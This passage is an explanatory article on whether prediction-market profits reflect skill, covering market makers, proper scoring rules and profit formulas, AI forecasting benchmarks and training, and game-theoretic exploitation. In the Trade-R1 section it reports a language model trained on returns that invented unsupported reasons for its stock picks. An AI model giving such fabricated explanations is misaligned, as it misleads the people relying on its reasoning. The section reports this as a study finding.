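| Strike later in the year | 0.07 | −0.27 | −0.20 |
| No strike that year | −0.20 | 0 | −0.20 |

Fan and colleagues applied this split to 9.3 million trades on geopolitical events. Among accounts that had bet on at least five questions about such events, 5.0 percent passed the test for predicting whether events would happen, exactly the share expected by chance, and 7.8 percent passed the test for predicting when. After allowing for luck, Fan and colleagues estimated that 1.4 to 3.8 percent had real skill at timing. Among accounts that had bet on at least ten questions, the estimate was 7.0 to 10.7 percent for timing and under 2 percent for predicting whether events would happen.

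They also selected accounts that passed on the earlier half of the questions. Of these accounts, 22.5 percent passed again for timing on the later half, compared with 9.0 percent of other accounts. This persistence is real but much lower than the 44 percent that Gómez-Cram and colleagues found across all of Polymarket. The geopolitical questions came from only 45 broader stories, such as the confrontation between the US and Iran, so a few surprises could affect many of the results.

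### Do winners keep winning?

A simpler test of persistence is whether profit in one period predicts profit in the next. In *Beyond Profit Rankings*, Jia and Sun (2027) followed 1,101 Polymarket wallets that had already met standards for profit and accuracy. A wallet that made money one week had 2.63 times the odds of making money the next. The relationship weakened when Jia and Sun excluded wallets with a profit of exactly zero in the earlier week, so part of it reflected the difference between active and inactive wallets. About 40 percent of the wallets they could classify by price preferred expensive contracts, which tend to produce runs of small gains.

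Related bets can make luck look like skill. When Jia and Sun treated related events as independent in simulations, 12.5 to 39.4 percent of the traders they identified as skilled were not. Accounting for the relationships reduced this false discovery rate to below 1 percent.

Jia and Sun also built a program that copied trades from promising wallets. In a simulation with 283 purchases, one large win turned a loss into a profit. The program gained 44.18 dollar-denominated tokens, but it would have lost 11.89 without a single bet on the cryptocurrency Ethereum that earned 56.07. The program also made 20 real purchases, 13 of them at a worse price than the wallet it was copying, and lost about $3. Twenty purchases are too few to show that copying fails.

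Even repeated wins may not be evidence of skill. Akey, Grégoire and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, studied 588 million Polymarket trades and found that traders' monthly performance was modestly persistent, but cautioned that this "may represent sample selection rather than skill". For instance, traders who make risky bets and lose may stop trading, so the risk-takers who remain will have had a run of good months even if none of them is skilled.

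### What makers earn for waiting

Repeated success can also come from providing a service, namely posting an offer and waiting for someone to accept it. A trader whose offer to buy at 48 cents is accepted when the midpoint is 50 gains 2 cents on average if the midpoint is accurate. Over enough events, such a trader would pass the sign-flipping test without predicting better than the market. Gómez-Cram and colleagues put market makers in a separate group, but other traders can also post offers occasionally. The accounts that Fan and colleagues found to be good at timing posted the offer in 62 percent of their trading volume, compared with 36 percent for other accounts, so some of their success may be payment for waiting.

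Makers give up the certainty of trading, and they risk trading with someone who knows more. Bartlett, writing with Maureen O'Hara, sets out when this is worthwhile. Let α be the share of trades that come from informed takers, ℓ the maker's average loss on those trades, *s* the maker's income from the spread and σ the extra amount that other takers overpay, all per contract. The maker at least breaks even if

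*s* + (1 − α)σ ≥ αℓ

In stock markets, a maker who trades with an informed person might lose a few cents before selling the shares on. Kalshi's makers mostly hold their contracts until the event is decided, so they can lose the full difference between the price and the final value of 0 or 100 cents. If a fifth of takers are informed and the price is 50 cents, these losses average 10 cents per contract. Kalshi's average half-spread of about 3 cents covers the losses only if no more than 6 percent of takers are informed. With a fifth informed, the maker would break even only if the other takers overpaid by 8.75 cents per contract on top of the half-spread.

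### When one taker's mistake covers another's knowledge

Takers on Kalshi overpay, especially in markets about a specific person or company. Contracts priced in the forties in these markets ended in Yes only 37 percent of the time. On average, prices in these markets were 4.5 percentage points above the rate at which the markets ended in Yes. The gap was only 0.2 points in markets about subjects such as inflation and share indices, where few people have private information.

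One of these markets asked whether Jeff Bezos would attend the 2026 Super Bowl. According to the Wall Street Journal, Bezos's stepson mentioned the family's plans at a fraternity event, and other members bought No. The makers who sold to them lost money, but so many other people bought Yes that makers as a group still finished $29,274 ahead. Makers lost $75,754 over the life of another market, on whether Netflix would mention "Warner Bros" on an earnings call. An executive said "Warner Brothers", which did not meet the rules, and traders who noticed bought No from makers who had not yet changed their prices.

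Across all the markets about particular people and companies, the makers' results were as follows.

| Outcome | Gained from takers who were wrong | Lost to takers who were right | Makers' net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | $18.22 million | $11.97 million | $6.25 million |
| Yes | $6.65 million | $8.31 million | −$1.66 million |

When the answer was No, makers gained 1.52 times as much from people who had bought Yes as they lost to people who had bought No. Not all of the $18.22 million that Bartlett calls a tax on optimism came from errors. Someone who pays 30 cents for a contract with a 30 percent chance of winning loses seven times in ten without making a mistake. The 4.5-point overpricing is better evidence of error, because it compares what people paid with how often they won.

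Makers earned 1.91 cents per contract in these markets and 0.82 cents in the markets on broader subjects. The 0.82 cents is probably closer to ordinary payment for a service, given how accurate the prices were. But the difference is not simply what makers gained from takers' errors, because if competent takers replaced the optimistic ones and informed traders stayed, makers would have to charge a wider spread or leave the market.

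Makers also can't easily collect the gains from optimism without providing the service. Bartlett calculated that makers who only sold Yes would have earned $9.91 million, instead of the $4.58 million that makers actually earned from both sides, but their results would have varied more than three times as much from market to market. Their worst fifth of markets all ended in Yes, and they often lost money in these because they had sold to people who knew the answer. Makers who also bought Yes had some protection against these losses.

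Deciding when to stop offering trades takes skill. At prices between 30 and 70 cents, makers in markets about particular people and companies usually made money on the next $500 of trading, but they lost $12 on average when recent trading had been most one-sided. A maker who noticed this pattern and withdrew in time could earn more than one who always stayed, although both would provide the same service the rest of the time.

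### Why both sides can appear to lose

Bürgi and colleagues found that Kalshi makers had an average return of −9.64 percent and takers −31.46 percent. Both averages can be negative, even though one person's loss is another's gain before fees, because they count every contract equally, however much it cost. Suppose one person buys Yes for 5 cents, another buys No for 95, and the event does not happen. The first loses 100 percent and the second gains 5.3 percent, so the average return is about −47 percent, even though the first has lost only 5 cents to the second.

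The gap between makers and takers partly reflects what they buy. Makers bought 56.5 percent of the contracts priced at 90 cents or more, but only 43.5 percent of those priced at 10 cents or less, which had the worst returns. Those who bought contracts at 50 cents or more earned 2.6 percent on average. Bürgi and colleagues explain this with a model in which people with stronger opinions choose to be takers because they would rather pay more than risk missing the trade. In the model, both groups lose money on cheap contracts because they slightly overestimate unlikely events.

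Posting an offer doesn't make a bad bet profitable. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, found that people on Polymarket lost money on cheap contracts at every level of experience, including when they posted their own offers. People who bought such contracts month after month did no worse than other buyers, so the losses don't seem to come from an especially incompetent group. This makes it harder to label particular accounts as weak counterparties. Whether buyers lost money at all depends on how the results are averaged. Buyers of contracts below 10 cents lost 6.3 percent when each contract was counted equally, but gained 4.1 percent when related contracts were grouped and each event was counted equally.

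### Who are the biggest winners?

Akey and colleagues found that the top 1 percent of profitable Polymarket users took 76.5 percent of the profits. This concentration alone is not evidence of skill, because if a few people bet far more than everyone else, the luckiest of them will take most of the gains even when everyone is guessing.

How the winners traded is more informative. Successful traders posted limit orders that proved well priced given the final outcome, while unsuccessful traders used market orders. This seems to differ from Della Vedova's finding, described earlier, that profit came from execution rather than from predicting outcomes. Both studies use Polymarket records from November 2022 to early 2026, so a different market or period cannot explain the difference. Akey and colleagues had more than twice as many trades, but a difference in measurement is the more likely explanation.

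Akey and colleagues judged orders against the final outcome, a measure that reflects both picking the right side and getting a good price. For the maker described earlier who bought at 48 cents, it includes the whole 52-cent profit on a winning contract, although only 2 cents came from execution. The studies also grouped traders differently. Akey and colleagues looked at people who had made money, so their orders must have turned out well on the whole. Della Vedova grouped accounts mainly by how often they traded, and the 49.9 percent accuracy that Quantpedia reports for bots is an average over winners and losers. Such an average could easily hide a small minority of good forecasters, like the one Gómez-Cram and colleagues describe.

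### Who pays for accurate prices?

Harris pointed out that traders who profit from errors can also make prices more informative. When a contract is too expensive, they sell it, which pushes the price towards its real value. Gómez-Cram writes in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* that about 3 percent of accounts produce most of this improvement. These accounts' trades predict later prices and final outcomes, and they react to news as soon as it arrives. Another of his studies found that, one day before companies announced their earnings, prediction markets correctly forecast 78 percent of outcomes, compared with 62 percent for Wall Street analysts.

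Fan and colleagues found less benefit from people who were good at timing. Knowing what these accounts had bought over the previous day did not improve forecasts based on current prices. Their trades may still have been useful, because prices may already have moved in response to them.

How a trader profits also affects whether the trading makes the price more accurate. The fraternity members who bought No drove the price of the Bezos contract from about 70 cents to 30, much closer to the right answer. The makers who sold Yes to optimistic fans profited from the same error but left the price high. Bartlett found that optimism in markets about particular people and companies grew as Kalshi expanded, even though makers were profiting from it. So the defence that exploiting errors makes prices more accurate applies better to people who trade against a wrong price than to those who wait for others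 to accept it.

Most of the people who benefit from accurate prices don't pay for them. Gómez-Cram acknowledges that the majority's losses fund the informed minority. Some of the losers may think the entertainment is worth the money, but they are unlikely to be trading to reduce a risk, as the farmer does, since Bartlett argues that few people use these markets for that. Bartlett also finds it hard to reconcile the losses of optimistic takers with a well-functioning market.

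Stricter rules on inside information would protect some optimistic takers from losing money to better-informed traders, but would also discourage some of the trades that correct prices. Kalshi bans trading by anyone with access to non-public information about a contract's subject. US securities law is generally narrower. It prohibits trades that breach a duty to the source of the information, partly so that people still have a reason to do research. Bartlett takes no position on which approach prediction markets should follow.

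Someone who wants the forecast could also pay for it. *Elite-Only Financial Markets*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, argues that successful speculators make most of their profits from less able ones, and that a market without the less able ones would probably need a subsidy. A sponsor could provide one through an automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy and sell. Good forecasters would then earn the sponsor's money by correcting the program's prices. This could work for a forecast that a government or company needs, but probably nobody would pay much to know whether Jeff Bezos is going to the Super Bowl.

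## Can an agent profit while forecasting worse than the market?

Yes. To make money from a bet on average, an agent only needs to know whether the price is too low or too high. It can badly misjudge the size of the error and still profit, even when the market's probability was closer to the truth than its own. An agent can also forecast better than the market and lose money because it bets badly. Della Vedova found that accuracy and profit were almost unrelated among human traders. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for how the two diverge.

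### Scoring a forecast

A scoring rule assigns a number to a probability forecast based on the outcome. The rule is proper if forecasters get their best average score by reporting what they believe, rather than by exaggerating or hedging.

The Brier score is the best-known example. For a yes-or-no event, it is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better. If an event has a 60 percent chance of happening, a forecast of 0.6 gets an average score of 0.24, a forecast of 0.5 gets 0.25 and a forecast of 0.9 gets 0.33. Gu and colleagues add the squared errors for Yes and No, which doubles these figures, and put a minus sign in front so that higher is better.

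A Bregman divergence measures how far apart two forecasts are under a particular scoring rule. It is the number of points a forecaster would lose on average by reporting one forecast when the other was correct. For the Brier score, it is the sum of the squared differences between the probabilities the two forecasts assign to each outcome.

### The profit formula

Gu and colleagues study what they call the proper bet, whose size depends on the forecast, the price and the scoring rule. With the Brier score, the trader subtracts the price of each outcome from its forecast, doubles the result and buys that many contracts, or sells them if the number is negative. The expected profit is then

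expected profit = score gap + divergence − liquidity loss

The score gap is the trader's expected score minus the market's, where the price serves as the market's forecast. The divergence is the distance between the trader's forecast and the price. The liquidity loss is the extra amount the trader pays when its own buying uses up the best offers.

In one of their examples, Yes and No contracts each cost 50 cents, and the agent gives Yes a 90 percent chance, but the true chance is 60 percent. With plenty of offers at 50 cents, the liquidity loss is zero and the proper bet gives these figures.

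| Term | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Market's expected score | −2 × 0.25 | −0.50 |
| Agent's expected score | −2 × 0.33 | −0.66 |
| Score gap | −0.66 + 0.50 | −0.16 |
| Divergence | 0.4² + 0.4² | 0.32 |
| Expected profit | −0.16 + 0.32 | 0.16 |

The agent buys 0.8 Yes contracts and sells 0.8 No contracts, which amounts to buying 1.6 Yes contracts. Each costs 50 cents and is worth 60, so the agent gains 16 cents on average.

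All of this money comes from people who sold Yes for less than it was worth. If they had charged 60 cents, nobody could have made an expected profit by trading at that price, however good their forecast. The score gap would then equal minus the divergence, so the two terms would cancel. A large divergence therefore leads to an expected profit only if the price is also wrong.

The agent still deserves some credit for identifying Yes as underpriced. But anyone who planned around its 90 percent forecast would be further from the truth than someone who used the market price.

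### Why the formula holds

One can draw a proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no event as a curve that bends upwards, with the probability of Yes along the bottom. The straight line that touches the curve at a forecast gives that forecast's score. The line's height at 1 is the score if the event happens, and its height at 0 is the score if it does not. Its height at 0.6 is the average score if the event has a 60 percent chance. Each line touches the curve at one point and lies below it everywhere else, so a forecast of 0.6 earns the highest average score when the chance is 60 percent.

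For Gu and colleagues' version of the Brier score, the curve is 2*x*² − 2*x*. Its tangent at the market's 0.5 is flat, with a height of −0.50. Its tangent at the agent's 0.9 has a slope of 1.6 and a height of −0.82 at 0.5. The divergence is the distance between the two tangents at 0.5, where the agent's is 0.32 below the market's.

The proper bet equals the difference between the two slopes, here 1.6 contracts. As the true chance rises above 0.5, the expected profit on 1.6 contracts grows at exactly the rate at which the agent's line catches up with the market's. At 0.6, it has caught up by 0.16, which is the expected profit, but it is still 0.16 behind, which is the score gap. So

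score gap = expected profit − divergence

and adding the divergence to both sides gives the formula for a market where trades don't move the price. The same reasoning works at 0 and 1, so the formula also holds for each actual outcome. If the event happens, for example, the agent gains 0.80, made up of a score gap of 0.48 and the divergence of 0.32. When the agent's buying does raise the price, subtracting the extra cost completes the result.

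### How a better forecaster can lose

Gu and colleagues also give an example with three possible outcomes, of which exactly one will happen.

| Outcome | Forecast | Price | True chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.85 |

The forecast and the price are both poor, but the forecast has the better expected Brier score. A trader who bets only on the largest disagreement with the market buys A for 10 cents. A is worth 5 cents, so the trader loses half the stake on average. The proper bet also includes buying A, but selling B, which costs 89 cents and is worth 10, more than covers the loss. The proper bet's expected profit is 0.72.

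The same thing can happen to someone who makes equal bets on several yes-or-no events. Suppose three unrelated contracts cost 50 cents each. A forecaster gives one an 80 percent chance, which is correct, and gives each of the others 55 percent when the true chance is 30. Overall, these forecasts are more accurate than the prices. But buying one of each gains 30 cents on the first and loses 20 on each of the others, for an expected loss of 10 cents. The proper bet is 1.2 of the first contract and 0.2 of each of the others, for an expected gain of 28 cents.

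The Kelly criterion, which sizes bets to maximize a bankroll's long-run growth, can fail too, because it treats the forecast as the true probability. Gu and colleagues prove that the proper bet is essentially the only rule that makes an expected profit whenever the forecaster has a better expected score than the market. Their guarantee requires the divergence to be at least as large as the liquidity loss. It ensures only that the expected profit is positive, so another rule may earn more in a particular case.

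### Why an automated market maker restores the link

An automated market maker charges more for each further contract, following a fixed formula. A trader who wants the highest expected profit keeps buying until the price reaches its own forecast, since up to that point each contract seems to be worth more than it costs. Gu and colleagues show that the trader ends up with exactly the proper bet, and that the liquidity loss exactly equals the divergence. The two cancel, which leaves

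expected profit = score gap

Suppose the agent that forecasts 90 percent trades with a program that uses the Brier score. The price rises steadily from 50 to 90 cents as the agent buys 1.6 contracts, so the agent pays an average of 70 cents per contract for contracts worth 60. It loses 16 cents, which equals its score gap. With this design, an agent profits on average only if its forecast is better than the market's.

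In an order book, the cost of a trade depends on the offers other people have posted. If someone is offering 1,000 contracts at 50 cents, the agent can buy 1.6 of them without moving the price, so its overconfidence costs it nothing. If there are few offers, the liquidity loss may exceed the divergence, and even an agent that forecasts better than the market can lose money.

The largest exchanges use order books rather than automated market makers. Someone has to fund each automated market maker in advance, which is impractical for thousands of markets, and its formula cannot adjust to news as human market makers can. Polymarket started with an automated market maker and later switched to an order book.

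### Testing the formula on AI forecasts

Testing a betting rule requires many forecasts, each recorded with the market price at the time. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes Prophet Arena, a benchmark that collects such forecasts from language models. It adds 20 prediction-market events a day. A search agent gathers news about each event, and every model receives the same news and current prices before giving its probabilities. After the event, the benchmark measures accuracy, the return from betting on the forecasts, and calibration, meaning whether events with a forecast of 70 percent happen about 70 percent of the time. A model could match the market's accuracy by repeating the price, but it would then have no reason to bet, so returns measure how much a model gains or loses by disagreeing with the market.

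Gu and colleagues used 94,453 forecasts from 18 models, each of which forecast at least 600 events on Kalshi and Polymarket. Some of the 18 are the same model with a different prompt. The researchers simulated trades at the recorded buying and selling prices, assuming that the trades would not move the market.

Five of the 18 models had better Brier scores than the market, by more than chance could easily explain. They were two versions of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. With the proper bet, all five made 26 to 39 percent on the money they staked. The table breaks down the returns of two of these models and four others, as percentages of the total stake.

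| Model | Score gap | Divergence | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (B) | 11.7 | 27.2 | 38.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 12.3 | 16.7 | 29.0 |
| GPT-5.5 (B) | −15.4 | 32.2 | 16.8 |
| Qwen 3.5+ (B) | −58.4 | 64.0 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | −65.0 | 64.8 | −0.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −52.4 | 45.6 | −6.8 |

GPT-5.5 (B) made a statistically significant profit without beating the market's score. However, the 95 percent confidence interval for its return runs from 2.3 to 33.3 percent, and among 13 models that did not beat the market, one could easily do this well by luck. Four other models also scored worse than the market but had positive returns, and chance could explain each of those returns. The algebra is therefore better evidence than these results that a worse forecaster can profit.

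GPT-5.4 disagreed strongly with the market, but its disagreements contained no useful information. Its poor score cancelled the divergence almost exactly.

### Comparing betting rules

The return also depended heavily on the betting rule. These percentage returns, calculated from the differences that Gu and colleagues report, are for one model that beat the market's score and one that did not.

| Betting rule | Claude Fable 5 | Gemma 4 31B |
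|---|---|---|
| Proper bet, using the Brier score | 29.0 | −6.8 |
| Equal stakes on every market | 2.2 | −3.5 |
| Only the largest disagreement on each question | −19.3 | −16.9 |
| Larger stakes on smaller disagreements | −4.6 | −1.0 |
| Simplified version of Kelly | 12.2 | −2.3 |
| Full Kelly criterion | −100.0 | −100.0 |

The proper bet is largest where a model disagrees most with the market. This sizing helped Claude Fable 5 but hurt Gemma, which would have lost less under more cautious rules. The full Kelly criterion wiped out both models because it reinvests the whole bankroll and treats every forecast as correct, so one confident mistake can be ruinous.

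Even among models that lose money, the more accurate ones don't reliably lose less. In another set of forecasts, Gu and colleagues compared seven models that usually stayed close to the market price with three that strayed further from it. The seven were better calibrated and scored better, but they lost 8.6 percent on average, against 7.2 percent for the other three. The seven placed their largest bets when they disagreed strongly with the market, and in those cases they were usually wrong. The difference in returns is small compared with the uncertainty in each model's result, but the seven models' greater accuracy didn't bring them a better return.

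Comparisons like these keep the forecasts the same and change the betting rule. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) tests Raven-Agent the same way. Raven-Agent is a trading program in which fixed code, rather than the language model, sizes each bet and limits the risk.

### A month of live trading

Gu and colleagues also gave an agent running Gemini 3 $200 to trade on Kalshi for 26 days in April and May 2026. It traded in 129 markets and finished with $360.67, a return of 80 percent after $26 in fees. Without its three best and three worst trades, the return was 24 percent. Nicole Kagan, a co-author, works at Kalshi Research, and Kalshi has a commercial interest in showing that good forecasters can make money on its exchange.

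The agent's best-documented trade was on whether the US oil reserve would be above 415 million barrels on 1 April. The government had announced a large release of oil, and the price of Yes had fallen to 12 cents. Gemini 3 worked out that the official figure counted stocks at 7 a.m. on a Friday, too early to include the first shipments. The agent bought 81 contracts and sold them the next day for 87 cents each. The people who sold at 12 cents had made an error that took careful reading to notice.

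Counting an earlier losing bet, the agent made about $46 in that market, more than a quarter of its profit for the month. Of the 80 percent return, 72 percentage points came from the score gap and 8 from the divergence. Unlike GPT-5.5 (B), this agent profited mainly because its forecasts were better than the prices, at least for the contracts where it had the most money. But one month with a few large wins can't establish that the advantage would last. Gu and colleagues describe the test as a check that the method can work despite real fees and limited offers, not as proof of a reliable profit.

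### What profit and a proper score each reinforce

A developer could train a forecasting agent on its profit or on a proper score, and these rewards can favour very different forecasts. Suppose again that Yes costs 50 cents and has a 60 percent chance of being correct, and that the agent makes the proper bet without moving the price.

| Agent's forecast | Score gap | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
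| 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | −0.16 | 0.16 |
| 1.0 | −0.30 | 0.20 |

The score is highest when the agent forecasts 0.6, the true chance. Profit keeps increasing as the forecast rises to 1, because a more extreme forecast means a larger bet on an underpriced contract. If the price were 70 cents, the most profitable forecast would be 0, although the event would be no less likely. Training on the score would therefore push the agent's forecasts towards the true chance, while training on profit would push them towards 0 or 1, depending on whether other traders overprice or underprice the contract. An agent that chose its bets directly, without stating a probability, would learn to bet as much as it could on the underpriced side.

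An agent that trades before the event is over may not need to predict the event. The live agent kept adjusting its position as prices changed, and for that strategy Gu and colleagues derive the same formula with the next market price in place of the true chance, so an agent can profit by predicting other traders. *Prediction Arena* (2026), a test in which language models trade real money on Kalshi, tells the models in its instructions that they can hold a bet until the event is decided, or trade on price movements and exit before then.

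Rewarding the growth of an agent's bankroll, instead of its profit in dollars, brings the goals of making money and forecasting well closer together. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) rewards an agent with the change in the logarithm of its wealth. If the agent spreads its whole bankroll across the outcomes in proportion to its beliefs, and the odds are fair, its expected reward equals the gap between its logarithmic score (another proper score) and the market's.

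Suppose the overconfident agent stakes 90 percent of its money on Yes and 10 percent on No. Its wealth grows by 16 percent per bet on average, but that average depends on rare runs of wins. Over many bets, its wealth will almost certainly shrink by about 25 percent per bet. A logarithmic reward would penalise this overconfidence, whereas a reward based on average profit in dollars would not. Grady and colleagues used the logarithmic reward to test existing models on a season of English football betting. Every model lost money on average, and the best lost 8 percent, though the bookmakers' odds included a margin of about 5 percent.

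### Models trained on proper scores

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a small language model using the Brier score as its reward. They tested it on 1,265 Polymarket questions, averaging the forecasts from seven runs. Its Brier score improved from 0.215 to 0.190, better than the 0.202 of OpenAI's much larger o1 but still well behind the market's 0.151. In a simulation where it bet on one contract per question, the model made $52, a return of more than 10 percent. This is another case of a model profiting while forecasting less accurately than the market, and here the developers had not trained it to make money.

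The training method can undo the benefit of a proper score. In GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, the model answers the same question several times, and training reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. The standard version also divides each reward by the spread of scores in the group. Suppose an event has a 20 percent chance, and the model's answers are all close to that. Small differences between the answers affect the Brier score four times as much if the event happens as if it does not. Dividing by the spread cancels this factor of four, so training gives the less likely outcome too little weight. The model's target would become about 6 percent instead of 20, according to a formula that Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derive in *AlphaBet*.

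Turtel and colleagues saw the effect in practice. With standard GRPO, 39 percent of their model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the probability scale, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, 8 percent of forecasts were in those two ranges.

Ye and colleagues left the division out and trained a model to search for evidence as well as to give probabilities. They scored the model on several dates before each event was decided, and its Brier score on new questions improved from 0.731 to 0.626. These scores are on a different scale from the previous ones because many of the questions had several possible outcomes. Ye and colleagues also swapped the evidence found by the original and trained models, which showed that training had improved both the search and the use of the evidence. When they restored the division, the Brier score got worse but the model picked the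 right outcome about as often, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

Different proper scores also produce somewhat different forecasters, although all the scores favour honest reporting. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the same model on five proper scores and tested it on 965 questions. All five versions had better Brier scores and calibration than the original model. Training on the Brier score gave the best Brier score (0.165, compared with 0.186 before training), and training on the logarithmic score gave the best calibration. Most differences between versions were small, and the main comparison used only one training run per score.

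Another option is to reward a model for matching the market price. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) reports better results with this target than with final outcomes, because outcomes are noisy. An event with a 60 percent chance is scored as either 0 or 1, while a good market price might be within a few points of 0.6 every time. But as Xu et al. (2026) point out in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, prices can contain traders' errors, which the model would learn to copy. A model that matched the market perfectly would never disagree with the price, so it could never profit from its forecasts.

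### Models trained on profit

Rewards based on market returns often don't require the agent to state a probability. In *Trading-R1* (2025), a language model chooses one of five recommendations, from strong sell to strong buy, and its reward depends on how the share then performs compared with the market. A correct strong recommendation gets a larger reward than a correct mild one, so the model has some reason to express confidence, but the reward doesn't measure whether strong recommendations are right 60 or 90 percent of the time.

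In *Trade-R1*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) give the clearest evidence of what such a reward can do. They trained a small model to choose Chinese shares from daily news and rewarded it only for returns above a market index over the next ten days. They then tested it over four later months in China and, without further training, in the US.

| Measure | Before training | After training on returns |
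|---|---|---|
| Return in China | 32.6% | 37.6% |
| Unsupported claims in China | 1.9% | 22.5% |
| Return in the US | 16.9% | 12.6% |

The model made more money in the market where it trained, but its explanations became much less faithful to the news. Sun and colleagues conclude that it had memorised which shares had been rising and was inventing reasons for choosing them. The lower US return fits this conclusion, though it varied considerably between runs and the test covered only four months. Adding rewards that checked the model's reasoning against the news largely removed the unsupported claims in China, but the US return stayed below that of the untrained model.

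In the simulated market of *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026), the traders had nothing to forecast, because each learned the asset's value before placing an order. A small model rewarded for profit and trained against copies of itself settled on ordering a quantity equal to that value. In one version of the market, this earned 15 percent more than competitive trading would have, about as much as a cartel could make. But the model traded the same way when alone, and it never reacted when Tran and Yu forced the other trader to change its orders. Its profit came from a fixed habit that happened to suit that market, though it looked like the result of strategy.

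## What does game theory say about beating weak opponents?

In a two-player zero-sum game, game theorists can measure a player's winnings against a fixed baseline, the highest average payoff the player can guarantee against any opponent. Luck aside, any winnings above this baseline come from the opponent's errors. Some errors benefit any sound player, while others benefit only a player who takes a risk to target them. Games with more players, or in which both sides can gain, have no single baseline.

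### Dividing a payoff into three parts

Suppose the winner of a round of rock-paper-scissors takes 1 point from the loser, and a tie is worth nothing. A player who chooses among the three moves at random, with equal probability, breaks even on average whatever the opponent does. No strategy can guarantee a higher average, because the opponent could also choose moves this way. The highest average a player can guarantee, here 0, is the equilibrium value of the game, and a strategy that guarantees it is an equilibrium strategy. John von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that every finite two-player zero-sum game has an equilibrium value.

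A best response is a strategy that earns the most against a particular opponent. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, define a strategy's exploitability as the equilibrium value minus the strategy's payoff against its worst possible opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing each move with equal probability has an exploitability of 0, while always playing paper has an exploitability of 1 because an opponent who always plays scissors wins every round.

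Let *v* be the equilibrium value, *e* an equilibrium strategy, *s* the strategy a player actually used and *o* the opponent's strategy. If *u*(*s*, *o*) is the average payoff from playing *s* against *o*, then

*u*(*s*, *o*) = *v* + [*u*(*e*, *o*) − *v*] + [*u*(*s*, *o*) − *u*(*e*, *o*)]

The first bracket is what an equilibrium player would also have earned from this opponent's errors. It is never negative, because equilibrium play guarantees at least *v*. The second bracket is what the player gained by departing from equilibrium to target this opponent, and it is negative if the departure was a mistake.

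In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent might play rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Always playing paper against this opponent wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, so it earns 0.25 per round on average. An equilibrium player averages zero against the same opponent. The table shows how always playing paper does against this opponent and three others.

| Opponent | Equilibrium value | Equilibrium player's gain | Gain from targeting | Total |
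|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours rock | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Forfeits 10% of rounds, otherwise even | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Forfeits 10% of rounds, otherwise favours rock | 0 | 0.10 | 0.225 | 0.325 |
| Always plays scissors | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

A player who forfeits loses a point whatever the other player chose, so even an equilibrium player benefits from an opponent's forfeits. But a player who chooses rock too often loses nothing on average until the other player responds by choosing paper more often.

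If the opponent who favours rock is replaced by a competent one who picks evenly, always playing paper earns 0 instead of 0.25, so the whole 0.25 is gain from counterparty error. But a competent replacement might notice that the other player always picks paper and switch to scissors. The paper player would then lose 1 point per round, a drop of 1.25 points rather than 0.25. Anyone who measures gains from error by substituting competent opponents therefore has to decide whether those opponents can adapt.

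Some games have several equilibrium strategies, and these can earn different amounts against the same weak opponent. Choosing a different equilibrium strategy moves part of the payoff from one bracket to the other, much as changing the benchmark price did for traders.

### Targeting an opponent takes skill

In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, an equilibrium player breaks even with everyone, so a player can gain a lasting advantage only by exploiting opponents' predictable play. People write programs that compete at this. *Rock Paper Scissors is not solved, in practice* describes about 20 hours of work on such programs, the best of which won 60 to 65 percent of matches against the field. The top programs won closer to 80 percent. A good program has to predict its opponent without becoming predictable itself. A program that picked at random could not be exploited, but it would win only about half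 of the matches that weren't drawn.

The random program would therefore rank first by exploitability but well below the leaders by matches won. Davis (2015) cites extensive evidence of similar disagreements in other games and explains that they arise because exploitability measures the worst case without considering how likely it is. An agent with low exploitability is hard to beat, but others may still win most of the available money.

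A program that always plays paper earns 0.25 per round against an opponent who favours rock, and so does a program that plays paper because it has worked out that preference. The identity counts both gains as targeting. But against an opponent who plays scissors half the time and each other move a quarter of the time, the first program loses 0.25 per round, while the second can switch to rock and keep earning 0.25. The stubborn and flexible sellers described earlier differed in the same way.

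### How much should a player risk?

A player can also target an opponent partially. One way is to play paper in two thirds of rounds, chosen at random, and pick evenly among the three moves in the rest. This earns 0.167 per round from the opponent who favours rock, with an exploitability of 0.67. Another way is to play paper two thirds of the time and rock the other third. This also earns 0.167, because rock breaks even against this opponent, but its exploitability is only 0.33, because playing rock reduces the player's losses if the opponent switches to scissors.

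A method called the restricted Nash response computes such compromises. As Ganzfried (2022) explains in *Safe Equilibrium*, the method assumes that the opponent follows the predicted strategy with probability *p* and otherwise plays a best response to the player. For the opponent who favours rock, setting *p* to 0.8 gives the mixture of paper and rock above.

In larger games the compromise can be much better. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, tested this in Leduc hold'em, a very small version of poker used in research. Against an opponent with many slight bad habits, setting *p* to 0.5 produced 46 percent of the gain of a full best response with only 6 percent of its exploitability.

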